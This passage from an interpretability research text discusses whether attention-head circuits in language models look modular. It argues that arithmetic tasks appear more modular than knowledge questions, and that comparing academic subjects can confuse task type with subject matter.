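The effect of model size is harder to judge. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* leaves open whether larger models have room for more separate circuits. Han and colleagues found their modules in much larger models, but no study has changed only the size across that range while keeping the unit, tasks and method the same. The six models with five heads removed show no consistent trend with size.

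Whether heads look modular may depend as much on the task as on the method. Arithmetic looks modular in nearly every study that includes it. It has two dominant heads in Llama-3.1-8B, the only circuit parts whose removal mainly damages their own task, and the largest share of heads that help in every fit. Knowledge questions look much less modular. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, the circuits of heads and MLP blocks for the two sets of science questions overlapped with a Jaccard index of 0.76 to 0.96. With one scoring method, they also overlapped heavily with the circuit for the color questions, which have the same multiple-choice format but need no science.

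Academic subjects mix these kinds of task in different proportions. Many chemistry and physics problems need calculation, while many biology questions ask for facts. Removing L16H21 and L15H13 from Llama-3.1-8B would probably damage answers about the mass of a reaction's product and the speed of a falling ball, but not answers about what the liver does. Comparing the subjects would then seem to show that chemistry and physics share a module that biology lacks, even though the two heads only supply numbers for a calculation. Testing calculation problems and factual questions separately in each subject would show that the difference comes from the type of task.
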